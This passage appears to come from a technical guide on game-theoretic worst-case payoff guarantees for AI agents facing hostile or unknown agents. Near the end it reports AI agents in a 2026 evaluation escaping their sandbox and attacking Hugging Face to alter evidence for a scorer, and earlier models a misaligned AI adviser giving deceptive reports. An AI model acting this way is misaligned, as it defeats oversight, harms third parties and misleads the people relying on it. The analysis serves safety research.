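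A profile that is both k-resilient and t-immune is called (k, t)-robust, but some texts use a stricter condition, in which a coalition must gain nothing even while t other agents act arbitrarily. *Gamu Blue* (2024) expresses this condition as an inequality and wrongly concludes from it that the t agents cannot harm the rest. In the three-agent game of Pykacz and colleagues, no agent can change its own payoff, so every profile satisfies the inequality for k = t = 1, yet agent 2 can cut agent 1's payoff from 2 to 1. A developer therefore has to check immunity separately.

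Many games have no robust equilibrium. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, one is guaranteed to exist in general only when k = 1 and t = 0, which is Nash equilibrium. Brenguier shows that in games that continue indefinitely, with long-run average payoffs, no algorithm can always decide whether a robust equilibrium exists if strategies may use both memory and randomness.

The platform's operator can sometimes change the game instead. Brenguier describes a file server with room for two waiting clients. In three of the four versions of the server's program that he considers, one client can gain at the other's expense by reconnecting at the right moment. The most promising is the fourth version, which checks the address of each new connection and looks at both places in the queue on every cycle.

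Limiting the number of deviators also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. If at most two of ten other agents deviate from known actions, and each has four actions, there are 436 combinations to test (1 + 10×3 + 45×9) instead of about a million. For payoffs between 0 and 1, checking one fixed strategy to within 0.05 at 95% confidence then takes about 790,000 runs instead of 3.5 billion.

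Besides limiting the number of deviators to t, the guarantee assumes that the remaining agents play their parts of x∗, so a well-meaning agent that follows a different convention counts as a deviator. The developer has to count agents rather than owners, because one owner may control several. If six of the ten others run the same software, a single bug can produce six deviators. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that simple definitions of resilience assume coalition members cannot talk to each other after agreeing on a strategy, which is a poor assumption for agents that exchange messages as they work.

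### Known and unknown agents together

A developer may know which agents to worry about, for example because it built some of the others. Brenguier's definition of immunity also applies to a named group, which can be all the strangers. If the designated agent leaves one copy of its file with a reliable agent from the same developer, it still gets its 5 no matter how many strangers there are.

Zhukovskiy and colleagues treat whatever the players cannot predict, including the actions of rivals, as an uncertain factor y that can take any value in a known set Y. They replace each payoff with what they call the strong guarantee,

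fᵢ[x] = min fᵢ(x, y), over every y in Y,

and then analyse the game among the known agents using these lower payoffs. If the known agents play the pure profile x, agent i gets at least fᵢ[x] whatever the strangers do. The minimum does not cover deviations by the known agents.

The method gives a weaker guarantee than it could when agents randomize, because it takes the minimum before averaging. In matching pennies, let the designated agent be the known player, and let y be the side that a stranger shows.

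| Designated agent shows | y = heads | y = tails | Strong guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both actions have a strong guarantee of −1, so every mixture of them does too. But an even mix has an expected payoff of 0 against heads and 0 against tails, so its floor is 0, which is also the maximin value. In general, if the agent plays action a with probability p(a),

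Σₐ p(a) min u₁(a, y) ≤ min Σₐ p(a) u₁(a, y).

On the left, y can depend on the action the agent draws, so −1 is the correct value only if the stranger sees the draw before moving. Otherwise, a developer who uses the strong guarantee understates by 1 what the agent can secure.

Zhukovskiy and colleagues also propose less pessimistic "vector guarantees". A list of payoffs, one for each agent, is a vector guarantee if no value of y gives every agent strictly less than the list does. They prefer these because the numbers can be higher, but the designated agent may get less than its number. Suppose y has two possible values, which give two agents payoffs of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The strong guarantees are 0 and 0. The list (4, 0) is a vector guarantee because neither value of y puts both agents below it, but the first agent can still get 0. Their method for constructing such lists minimises one agent's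 payoff and takes the others' payoffs at the same y. The designated agent gets a real guarantee only if its payoff is the one minimised.

### A limit on the probability of hostility

Sam Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* assumes a given probability that the others are hostile. With one other agent, that agent acts to minimise the designated agent's payoff with probability h, and otherwise plays a best reply to the designated agent's strategy. The designated agent plays a best reply to this mixture. At h = 0 the result is a Nash equilibrium, and at h = 1 the designated agent plays a maximin strategy.

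The guarantee is easy to state. If ρ is the strategy that the developer expects from a rational opponent, and the opponent follows it with probability at least 1 − h, then any strategy x₁ has an expected payoff of at least

(1 − h) u₁(x₁, ρ) + h × floor(x₁),

whatever the opponent does the rest of the time. In the earlier delegation example, if a rational agent would be honest, delegating guarantees 10(1 − h) − h, or 10 − 11h. That beats the 1 from working alone until h reaches 9/11, the same break-even point as before. If h was wrong and the other agent is certain to be hostile, delegating pays −1.

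In Harsanyi's game, the strategy moves from Nash to maximin play at h = 1/2. If the other agent plays Left, the designated agent gets 3 from Top and 1 from Bottom. If the other agent plays Right, it gets 0 from Top and 2 from Bottom. The designated agent is therefore willing to mix Top and Bottom only if the other agent plays Left half the time overall. A hostile opponent plays Right whenever the designated agent plays Top more than a quarter of the time.

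- If h is below 1/2, a rational opponent can play Left often enough to make up for this. It is willing to mix only if the designated agent plays Top with probability 4/5, which is the Nash strategy.
- If h is above 1/2, even a rational opponent that always plays Left cannot make up for it. The balance holds only if the hostile opponent also plays Left some of the time, which requires the designated agent to play Top with probability 1/4. That is the maximin strategy.

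However, the designated agent's expected payoff is 3/2 at every h, which is no more than its maximin value. When h is below 1/2, the safe equilibrium strategy therefore has a lower worst-case payoff than the maximin strategy, without a higher expected payoff.

One of Ganzfried's examples has the same weakness. A defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The paper does not give the floors in the last column, but they follow from its payoffs.

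| Probability of hostility h | Defender's probabilities for the three targets | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The strategy becomes safer as h rises, but the expected payoff is −0.96 in every row. The defender is willing to mix over all three targets only if each gives it the same expected payoff, and this condition determines how often the attacker chooses each one. So the concept is useful in games like the delegation example, where a rational opponent would give the agent more than its maximin value.

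Safe equilibrium also does not determine which equilibrium to play. When h is below 1/12, the doorway game has three safe equilibria, in which the designated agent always goes, always yields, or goes with probability 1/12. At h = 0.05, its payoffs are 3.3, 1 and about 2.83, respectively.

The definition has a more serious gap when there are several opponents. It considers only how each hostile agent could minimise the designated agent's payoff on its own, taking the others' behaviour as fixed. In the example with two copies of a file, suppose both other agents are certain to be hostile. The profile in which they keep their copies still counts as a safe equilibrium with a payoff of 5, because neither could lower the payoff alone.

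If the developer can predict what the other agent will do, it can choose the best reply to that prediction among strategies with a high enough floor, instead of computing an equilibrium. In Harsanyi's game, suppose the developer expects Left. Playing Top with probability p, for p of at least 1/4, earns 1 + 2p if the prediction is right and has a floor of 2 − 2p. A developer who requires a floor of 1 would choose p = 1/2 and expect a payoff of 2. Ganzfried notes that in two-player zero-sum games this is equivalent to an earlier method, restricted Nash response, in which the opponent follows the prediction with a fixed probability and otherwise plays a best reply. Replying to a prediction also avoids much of the computation, since finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact algorithm for safe equilibria took about four seconds on average for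 two agents with 25 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three agents with five each.

### A limit on what the others will give up

An agent that harms another often has to give something up to do it. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, build a guarantee on this. The designated agent commits to a strategy, and the others respond with a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the others draw a combination of actions from a shared distribution, and none of them could raise its average payoff by committing to one fixed action before the draw. The designated agent chooses the strategy with the best result against the worst of these equilibria:

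max over x₁ of min u₁(x₁, y), over every y in X(x₁),

where X(x₁) is the set of equilibria that can follow x₁. The others may coordinate, so the set includes joint attacks that cost the attackers nothing.

To allow for imperfect opponents, the set can also include profiles in which each agent could gain at most some tolerance δ by changing its strategy. In the delegation example, suppose the other agent gets 2 for honest work and 1 for sabotage. It can then sabotage the work with probability at most δ, so delegating guarantees 10 − 11δ. If δ is 1 or more, any amount of sabotage is allowed and the guarantee falls to the floor of −1. If the other agent got the same payoff for sabotage as for honest work, the guarantee would be −1 even at δ = 0, so the guarantee depends on knowing the others' payoffs.

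Zhao and colleagues give a formula for choosing δ to cover three departures from perfect rationality, but it is unreliable. If the others' true payoffs may differ from the developer's estimates by up to γ, the formula sets δ to γ, when it should be 2γ, as with equilibria of estimated games. If the others may look beyond their immediate payoff, the formula sets δ above the largest payoff in the game. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every behaviour is within that tolerance, so the guarantee against far-sighted agents is just the ordinary floor.

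Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that it becomes easier in smooth games, the class used to bound the price of anarchy, if an approximate answer is enough. When agents share resources and the loss from using each resource rises linearly with its use, their algorithm finds an equilibrium that does at least 40% of the greatest possible harm, minus a small error. The algorithm can therefore underestimate the harm. If it finds a loss of 2, the designated agent could lose 5 or slightly more in the worst equilibrium.

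For larger games, they replace part of the algorithm with ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such proof, and test the result by experiment. In one test with four players and seven actions each, the trained agent averaged a reward of −53 against opponents that sacrificed some of their own reward to lower its reward. An agent trained against ordinary learners averaged −232. These averages exclude the 10 of each method's 20 runs that did worst in a validation test.

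The results were weaker in a simulated economy, where the trained agent set taxes. With the most risk-averse taxpayers, its policy scored 164 on a measure of social welfare. A tax policy from ordinary training scored 123, but a standard formula from economics scored 189. Zhao and colleagues state that their policy is within a standard error of the best for every type of taxpayer. That is incorrect here, because their policy scored 25 below the formula and the standard errors are 9 and 1. Later work on robust learning has tried other limits on behaviour. For example, the risk-averse method of Gonzales and colleagues penalises departures from what the agent expects the others to do, regardless of how much the others lose by departing.

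### Advice from an AI of unknown alignment

An agent that relies on another for advice may not know whether the adviser shares its aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this with a medical example. A designer decides which patients to treat, and gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows what fraction p of patients need treatment, and chooses which further patient attributes to reveal to an AI. The AI knows how these attributes relate to the need for treatment and reports the relationship. An aligned AI tells the truth. A misaligned AI tries to minimise the designer's payoff, but its report has to agree with what the designer already knows.

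The designer controls the risk by limiting how many patients the AI can single out. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that 10% of them have. The designer's payoff ranges from −0.1, if none of that 10% need treatment, to 0.1, if all of them do. The AI cannot persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the designer knows that only 30% need it.

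When p is below 1/3, the best available pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs are (−q, q), where q is the share of patients the AI can single out, from 0 to p. Fudenberg and Liang call q = 0 the distrust point and q = p the trust point. Suppose the designer puts weight α on the worst case, where α can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned. The designer should then withhold all the attributes, which gives q = 0, when α is above 1/2, and choose q = p when α is below 1/2. A designer who uses weights never needs the points in between, but a designer who must keep the worst case above a fixed limit, such as −0.1, does need them.

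A misaligned AI can do more harm when p is closer to 1/2. Suppose 40% of patients have a certain attribute, and they are exactly the patients who need treatment. The AI can report that no patients with the attribute need treatment and that two-thirds of those without it do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the designer's data. The designer then treats the 60% who do not need treatment and gets −0.6, instead of the 0.4 an aligned AI would have produced.

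Fudenberg and Liang show that an intermediate "hedge" point is now worth considering. If the attribute singles out just under 20% of patients, the AI can no longer argue convincingly for treating the rest, and the payoffs are about −0.2 and 0.2.

| Choice | Worst case | Best case | Optimal when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
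| Distrust | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Within the model, the worst-case payoffs are guaranteed minimums, because they hold for any report by the AI and any relationship between attributes and need. The best-case payoffs are much less secure, because they assume that the attributes turn out to be perfectly informative. If an aligned AI could deliver only half of the best-case gain, the break-even probability of misalignment for p below 1/3 would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

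The floors also depend on the designer's own data and on checking every report against that data. In the example where 30% of patients need treatment and 10% have the attribute, a designer who skipped the check could follow a report that recommended treating only the other 90%. At worst, all of the untreated 10% would need treatment. The treated 90% of the population would then be made up of 20% who need treatment and 70% who don't, so the designer would get −0.5 instead of −0.1.

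## What repeated play adds

The guarantees so far cover a single encounter. An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can also react to earlier rounds. With one criterion, this does not raise the payoff it can guarantee. Whatever rule the agent follows, some combination of the others' actions holds its expected payoff to the maximin value v or less in each round, and the guarantee must cover that combination. Repetition can help when there are several criteria, by raising the guaranteed average on all of them at once.

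### Which averages an agent can force

Take the earlier game with two data stores, where each criterion is 1 if its store survives the round and 0 otherwise.

| | L: intruder attacks store 1 | R: intruder attacks store 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a: agent guards store 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b: agent guards store 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In one round, the best equal floors are 1/2 and 1/2. Over many rounds, the agent can force averages of 3/4 and 3/4.

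This follows from a theorem in Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). A set S of payoff vectors is approachable if the agent has a rule for choosing each round's strategy, based on the history so far, that brings its average payoff vector arbitrarily close to S whatever the others do. A closed, convex set S is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the others, the agent has a reply whose expected payoff vector lies in S.

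That condition lets the agent see y before it replies, so it is not enough in a single round where the agent must choose without seeing y. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives the example of two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1, where the first wants the numbers to match. The first player could match any number it saw, but no single choice matches every number the opponent might pick. Over T rounds, though, it can copy the opponent's previous number each time, which keeps the two players' averages within 1/T of each other.

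An equivalent condition is easier to compute. Suppose the developer wants two payoffs to average at least c₁ and c₂. These targets are approachable exactly when, for every weight λ from 0 to 1, the maximin value of λ times the first payoff plus (1 − λ) times the second is at least λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂.

In the data-store game, an agent that plays a with probability p has an expected weighted sum of 1 − λ(1 − p) against L and 1 − (1 − λ)p against R. These are equal at p = λ, so the maximin value is

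1 − λ(1 − λ).

This is lowest at λ = 1/2, where it is 3/4, so 3/4 is the highest target the agent can force on both criteria. The intruder can prevent anything better by tossing a fair coin each round to choose which store to attack. Half its attacks then hit the unguarded store, whatever the agent does, and the two averages add up to 3/2, so they can't both exceed 3/4.

An agent that knew how often the intruder attacked each store could get 3/4 on both criteria in one round. Repeated play gives it the same result without that knowledge. The condition uses the ordinary weighted sum, in which the others use a single strategy, because attacks on different criteria must now be made in the same rounds.

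Repeated play also lets the agent guarantee higher unequal targets. Working through every λ shows that c₁ and c₂, each between 0 and 1, are approachable when √(1 − c₁) + √(1 − c₂) ≥ 1. If store 1 must survive 80% of the time, the agent can guarantee that store 2 survives about 69% of the time, compared with 20% in a single round. The agent can also guarantee the earlier targets of 0.7 and 0.5 as averages, although no strategy can guarantee them in one round.

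### Blackwell's algorithm

The proof supplies a rule for choosing each strategy, which Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, sets out. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It computes its average payoff vector so far. If this lies in S, it can play anything.
2. Otherwise, it finds the nearest point of S and uses the gap on each criterion as that criterion's weight.
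3. It plays the maximin strategy for the weighted sum, which it can find with the usual linear programme.

In the data-store game, the agent guards store 1 with a probability equal to its share of the total shortfall, where each store's shortfall is how far its survival rate is below the target of 3/4. Suppose store 1 has survived 5 of 10 rounds and store 2 has survived 7. Their shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.05, so the agent guards store 1 with probability 5/6. If each store's survival in the next round is weighted by its share of the shortfall, the expected sum is 31/36, or about 0.86, whichever store the intruder attacks. This is above 3/4, so it pulls the average towards the target.

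To see how fast this works, write f̄ₜ for the average after t rounds, φₜ for the nearest point of S and dₜ for the distance between them. If the next payoff vector is f, then

(t + 1)²dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²dₜ² + ‖f − φₜ‖² + 2t(f̄ₜ − φₜ)·(f − φₜ).

The maximin strategy in step 3 makes the last term zero or negative in expectation. The expected value of t²dₜ² therefore grows by at most a constant per round, so the bound on the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Kroer's bound is 2/√T when no payoff vector is longer than 1. In the data-store game, the same argument bounds the root-mean-square distance by about 1.03/√T, which falls to 0.05 after 425 rounds and to 0.01 after 10,625.

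The agent needs its own payoff table and a record of its past payoff vectors. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with the learner's next action depending only on those vectors. The other agents can learn, coordinate or change their aims, and the agent can even meet a new stranger every round. But the payoff table must stay the same, and the other agents must not see the agent's current random draw.

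An agent may also value early rounds more than late ones. *Approachability with Discounting* (Carmona, 2021) proves that for convex sets, a discounted version of approachability is equivalent to Blackwell's. But an impatient agent gains little from repetition, since with a discount factor of 1/2 the first round makes up half the total. For nonconvex sets, *Weak Approachability* proves only that either the agent can approach the set or the others can keep it away, in a weaker sense that lets the strategy depend on the number of rounds.

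### No-regret learning

Repeated play can also help an agent with a single criterion do better against weak opponents. Against an agent that always plays Left in Harsanyi's game, the maximin strategy earns only 3/2 per round, while a no-regret learner eventually averages close to 3.

Let aₜ be the designated agent's action in round t and bₜ the others' actions. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over a of Σₜ u₁(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u₁(aₜ, bₜ).

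Regret, R_T, is how much more the best single action would have earned over T rounds than the agent did, against the same moves by the others. A no-regret rule keeps the average regret per round, R_T/T, close to zero in the long run against every opponent. Let v be the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee in a single round. Given how often the others made each move, the best single action earns at least v per round, so the agent's average payoff is at least v − R_T/T.

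One such rule, regret matching, applies Blackwell's algorithm to the list of regrets, with the target that none be positive. The designated agent plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Suppose that in ten rounds of Harsanyi's game the other agent played Left six times and Right four times, and the designated agent earned 12. Top would have earned 18 and Bottom 14, so the regrets are 6 and 2, and the designated agent plays Top next with probability 3/4. Abernethy and colleagues prove that any no-regret algorithm for a broad class of problems can be converted into one for approachability, and the reverse.

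MIT OpenCourseWare's *Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) gives a regret bound of √((T/2) ln K) for another rule, exponential weights, with K actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's game has a payoff range of 3, so after 1,000 rounds the average regret is at most about 0.056. The agent therefore averages at least 1.44 against any opponent and at least 2.94 against one that always plays Left. No-regret rules can also be used to prove the minimax theorem, an exercise in Hebrew University's *Playing games with Hannan, Von-Neumann, and Blackwell*.

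### Opponents who react

Regret is calculated with the others' moves held fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted to different behaviour. This makes it a poor standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the designated agent's previous move, always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to each move the other agent made. Always cooperating earns 3 per round but has a regret of 2 per round. Against any opponent, each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret, so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. It keeps its guarantee of 1 per round but gives up the 3 per round it could have earned by cooperating with tit-for-tat.

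Researchers have defined other kinds of regret that account for opponents' reactions, often by assuming that the effect of a deviation lasts at most m rounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) argues that an early deviation can affect play for much longer, even if every player has a finite memory. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round needs to remember just one round, but a single defection makes it defect forever.

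Even a well-meaning partner can be hard to learn about. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. The partner uses fictitious play, so it chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the designated agent's past actions. After 1,000 rounds of A, the designated agent has to play B for about 500 rounds, earning nothing, before the partner switches, so a trial of 100 rounds would suggest that B is worthless.

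No learning rule can avoid this kind of problem entirely. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) compares a learner with the best strategy in a finite set of candidates. It proves that for any number of actions from three up, there is a two-player game and a candidate set where, whatever the learner does, some adaptive partner holds its average payoff below what the best candidate would have earned. The result holds even if partners are restricted to a class that includes fictitious play in fully cooperative games. A developer can therefore require the maximin value against every partner, but has to choose which partners the agent should do well with.

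### Exploiting some opponents safely

In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham built this choice into three requirements for a learning agent. It should get close to the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents. Against a copy of itself, it should do about as well as it would at an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. Against anyone else, it should stay close to its maximin value. Their algorithm monitors its average payoff and switches to the maximin strategy if the average drops too low.

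Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed a method for repeated zero-sum games that, unlike Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, does not assume a probability that the opponent is hostile. The agent keeps a budget k and may play any strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v − k, where v is the game's value. After each round, it adds its expected payoff against the opponent's actual move to the budget and subtracts v. The budget can never fall below zero, so if it starts at k₀, the agent's total expected payoff over T rounds is at least Tv − k₀.

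Ganzfried and Sandholm start the budget at zero, so the agent risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. In some games, the budget never grows and the agent never takes a risk. This would happen in the earlier delegation example, because working alone always yields exactly 1, the maximin value.

The safety argument uses only u₁, so a developer can apply it outside zero-sum games and allow a small initial budget. Suppose the budget starts at 10. Each sabotaged job has a payoff of −1 and reduces the budget by 2, while each honest job has a payoff of 10 and adds 9. If the first five jobs were sabotaged, the budget would run out and the agent would then work alone. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's average payoff is at least 0.99 whatever the other agent does. If the other agent is honest 95% of the time, delegating gives an average payoff of 9.45.

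This answers much of the objection that maximin play is too cautious, at least when the stakes in each round are small. But an adversary could behave honestly for 100 jobs, raising the budget to 910, and then sabotage 455 in a row without breaking the guarantee on the total. Capping the budget at 10 prevents this, because the agent can then fall at most 10 behind the maximin payoff from any point onwards. An agent that is honest 95% of the time would exhaust a full budget only by sabotaging five jobs in a row.

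Anthony DiGiovanni and Ambuj Tewari (2022) also consider opponents that exploit an agent's willingness to adapt. Their algorithm searches among methods suited to different classes of opponent and switches to enforcing a fair outcome if it finds evidence of exploitation. Exploiting the algorithm then lowers the opponent's average payoff per round by a fixed amount, which deters an opponent that cares about its own payoff but not one that only wants to do harm.

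### Choosing the weights during play

An agent with several criteria can also change their weights as it plays. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) separates the true weights, which measure the agent's success, from the working weights it uses to choose actions. One learner picks the working weights for a block of rounds and judges them by the true weights, while another uses the working weights to choose actions within the block.

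In the test game, each player chooses B or S. Under the true weights, the designated agent gets about 1.41 if both choose B, 0.71 if both choose S and 0 otherwise. Its opponent prefers S. Each of 1,000 runs lasted 10,000 rounds. When both players used a standard no-regret learner with fixed weights, 53% of runs settled on B. When the designated agent could change its weights every 500 rounds, 82% settled on B, 9% on S and 9% on neither.

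One of the three available sets of weights puts negative weight on two criteria, which makes B the better action for the designated agent whatever its opponent does. An agent that uses these weights learns to keep playing B, and an opponent that adapts will play B too. If the opponent keeps playing S instead, both get 0, which is below the designated agent's maximin value of about 0.47. The outer learner may eventually abandon these weights, but the method does not guarantee that the agent will get 0.47.

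The regret bounds do not fill this gap because they apply to the algorithm's estimates of its losses, which it shrinks to keep them stable. At the experiment's settings, the estimated payoff of an action played 5% of the time is on average only a fifth of its true payoff. Even if the bound applied to true payoffs, it would allow an average regret of about 0.53 per round at these settings, which is more than the maximin value. This allowed regret would not fall with longer play unless the blocks also grew.

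Asadollahi and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee. They assume that the opponent responds to payoffs, and they do not expect changing the weights to help against a fully adversarial one. The simulations support the method against one kind of learner. Blackwell's algorithm also changes its weights during play, but to meet a fixed target, and its guarantee holds against every opponent.

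### Reasoning agents and equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, claims that language-model agents can reach equilibrium in repeated games without special training. The agent keeps a list of strategies that its opponent might be following and updates their probabilities as it observes play. It then samples one strategy from the list and plays a best reply to it. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, under these conditions:

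- Every player learns to predict play and eventually comes close to a best reply to its predictions.
- Each player's list includes the strategy that its opponent is actually following, and the evidence eventually rules out alternatives that would call for a different reply.
- At least one player could get its minmax payoff or more by openly committing to a single action, if the others then played their best replies.

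An arbitrary opponent can break the first two conditions, because it need not learn or play best replies, and no finite list contains every strategy it might use. The last condition excludes Harsanyi's game, where the designated agent earns at most 1 by openly committing to one action, less than its minmax payoff of 3/2. The theorem therefore does not cover games in which both players need to hide their actions, where an unpredictable strategy matters most.

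Kang also analyses a simpler method that predicts the opponent's next action and plays the best reply. This method never randomises, so an opponent that knows the rule and the history can predict the agent's next action. In Harsanyi's game, such an opponent could keep the agent's payoff at 1 or less in every round.

The experiments used two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games, with 20 runs per condition. Kang scored play in rounds 190 to 200. When the agents knew their payoffs, both methods matched some equilibrium action in every run. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern to the agents and told them the opponent might follow it. The agents that sampled whole strategies followed the pattern at least 99.5% of the time in every game, while those that predicted only the next action never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, those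 that sampled whole strategies followed the pattern 73–79% of the time, and those that predicted only the next action did so 0–15% of the time.

This is good evidence that planning against whole strategies helps two copies of a model sustain cooperation once they have been told what to expect, but it does not test play against an unfamiliar agent. In Kang's Prisoner's Dilemma, the suggested pattern is to cooperate, defect for three rounds after being exploited, and then cooperate again. Mutual defection gives each player 0, and cooperating with a defector gives −5. Against an opponent that always defects, an agent that kept to this pattern would average −1.25 per round, although it could guarantee itself 0 by always defecting. A reasoning agent might notice and switch, but only if its list of strategies includes one that fits the behavior it observes.

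### Losses that later rounds cannot repair

Averages are useful only if a good round can make up for a bad one. Blackwell's algorithm protects a data store more after the store's average survival rate has dropped, so the store has to fall before the agent reacts. If a store that falls once is lost for good, an average survival rate of 3/4 doesn't help.

Choosing at random again in each round also becomes harmful. If the agent guards each store with probability 1/2 every time and the intruder attacks store 1 ten times, store 1 survives with probability 1/1,024. The agent would do better to toss a coin once and guard the chosen store in every round. Each store then survives all ten rounds with probability at least 1/2, even if the intruder learns the choice after the first round. To find such a strategy, the developer has to treat all the rounds as a single game and score its final result.

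A very large loss weakens regret bounds even if play can continue. With two actions and a payoff range of 1,000, the bound for exponential weights guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about 347,000 rounds, and the agent could suffer many such losses before then. A budget rule is stricter. If sabotage in the delegation example caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, an agent with a budget capped at 10 could delegate with a probability of at most about 1% in any round, and not at all once the budget was used up. The agent can follow this rule only if the payoff table includes the loss, because otherwise it would learn of an irreversible loss only after suffering it.

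## Where AI agents fit the model and where they do not

A developer who computes a guaranteed minimum payoff for a deployed AI agent assumes that the payoff table lists everything the other agents can do, that each payoff measures what the developer cares about, that the others cannot predict the agent's random choices, and that the agent carries out the computed strategy. Each of these assumptions can fail when the agents are language models that write code, exchange messages and learn about their surroundings as they work.

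### An action missing from the list

Suppose the designated agent can submit its work directly or through a folder it shares with another agent. The developer lists two actions the other agent can take, approving the work or rejecting it, but has not thought of the fact that the other agent can also alter the file.

| | Other approves | Other rejects | Other alters the file (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
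| Designated agent uses the shared folder | 6 | 4 | −20 |
| Designated agent submits directly | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The developer computes a floor of 4 for the shared folder and 3 for direct submission from the first two columns, and so chooses the folder. The folder's true floor is −20. A million more test runs of the listed combinations would make the 6, the 4 and the 3s more precise but would not reveal the −20. The earlier guarantee of v̂ − ε does not apply, because it requires an estimate within ε for every profile.

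If the list of the other agents' actions is incomplete, the calculated floor can be too high but never too low, because adding an action cannot raise a minimum. Leaving out one of the designated agent's own actions is less serious, because the payoff the developer promised still holds even if the agent misses a better strategy.

A developer who suspects that the list is incomplete can set an upper limit u on the probability of an unlisted action. If the worst payoff from such an action is −20, the shared folder guarantees an expected payoff of at least 4(1 − u) − 20u. This is better than 3 if u is below 1/24, or about 4%. After 71 independent encounters without an unlisted action, the developer can be 95% confident that the probability of one was below 1/24 during the test, but an adversary could behave well until the test is over.

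It is safer for the platform's operator to remove the action. If the other agent has no permission to write to the folder, the third column disappears and the floor is 4 again, as long as the software enforces that restriction.

### Modelling an attack after the event

In July 2026, agents in a cyber-security evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators' model of the interaction did not cover such an attack. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) has since presented a game-theoretic model of it.

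A mean field game describes a very large number of interchangeable agents, each of which responds to the population as a whole instead of to particular others. In Graber's model, each agent already has the right answer to its test task but believes, with probability π, that the scorer will check how it got that answer. By attacking, it may be able to alter the evidence, but it risks being shut down. Let c be the rate at which it expects attackers to be caught. Let r be the highest rate at which it expects an attack to fix the evidence, counting any benefit to other agents that it cares about. Graber proves that no agent attacks unless

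π > c/(c + r).

If c and r are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If nobody can alter the evidence, r is 0 and the threshold is 1, so agents have no reason to attack unless they are certain of a check.

An operator can use this result without knowing much about the agents' dispositions, but it assumes that they attack only to protect their scores. That assumption fits most of the record. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.

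Graber chose six features of the record in advance and tested whether the model could reproduce them. The simplest version nearly matched the share of agents that attacked (54%, compared with 57% in the record) and the hour of the main surge. It did not reproduce a 32-hour period in which a steady 22% of the agents present were attacking, and 309 agents started attacking in its busiest hour, compared with 100 in the record. A three-parameter curve not based on a game fitted the growth of the attack better than the model did.

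The fit improved greatly when Graber let the agents' beliefs differ and gave the model the times of six discoveries that had made the attack easier. One version of this model matched five of the six features even though no agent's payoff depended on what the others did. Strategic interaction between the agents therefore explains little of how the attack grew. About 8% of the agents still present near the end were not attacking, and no version explained why.

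The model could not produce the discoveries at the right times either. When Graber made the discoveries depend on how many agents were attacking, they came hours too late. In the record, about a dozen agents made the discoveries and directed others, so treating all the agents as interchangeable leaves out the ones that mattered most here. Each discovery gave the agents a new way to attack, so a model that needs the discoveries as inputs could not have completed the evaluators' list of actions beforehand.

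### Payoffs that measure the wrong thing

More test runs reduce sampling error, but they do not correct a payoff that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each task that an automated checker passes, and the checker wrongly passes a fifth of failed tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time then averages 0.6 instead of 0.5, and more runs only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. The developer could correct for this if the checker's error rate were fixed. But the other agents may be able to steer the agent into failures that the checker always misses, in which case the measured payoff could be 1 when the true payoff is 0.

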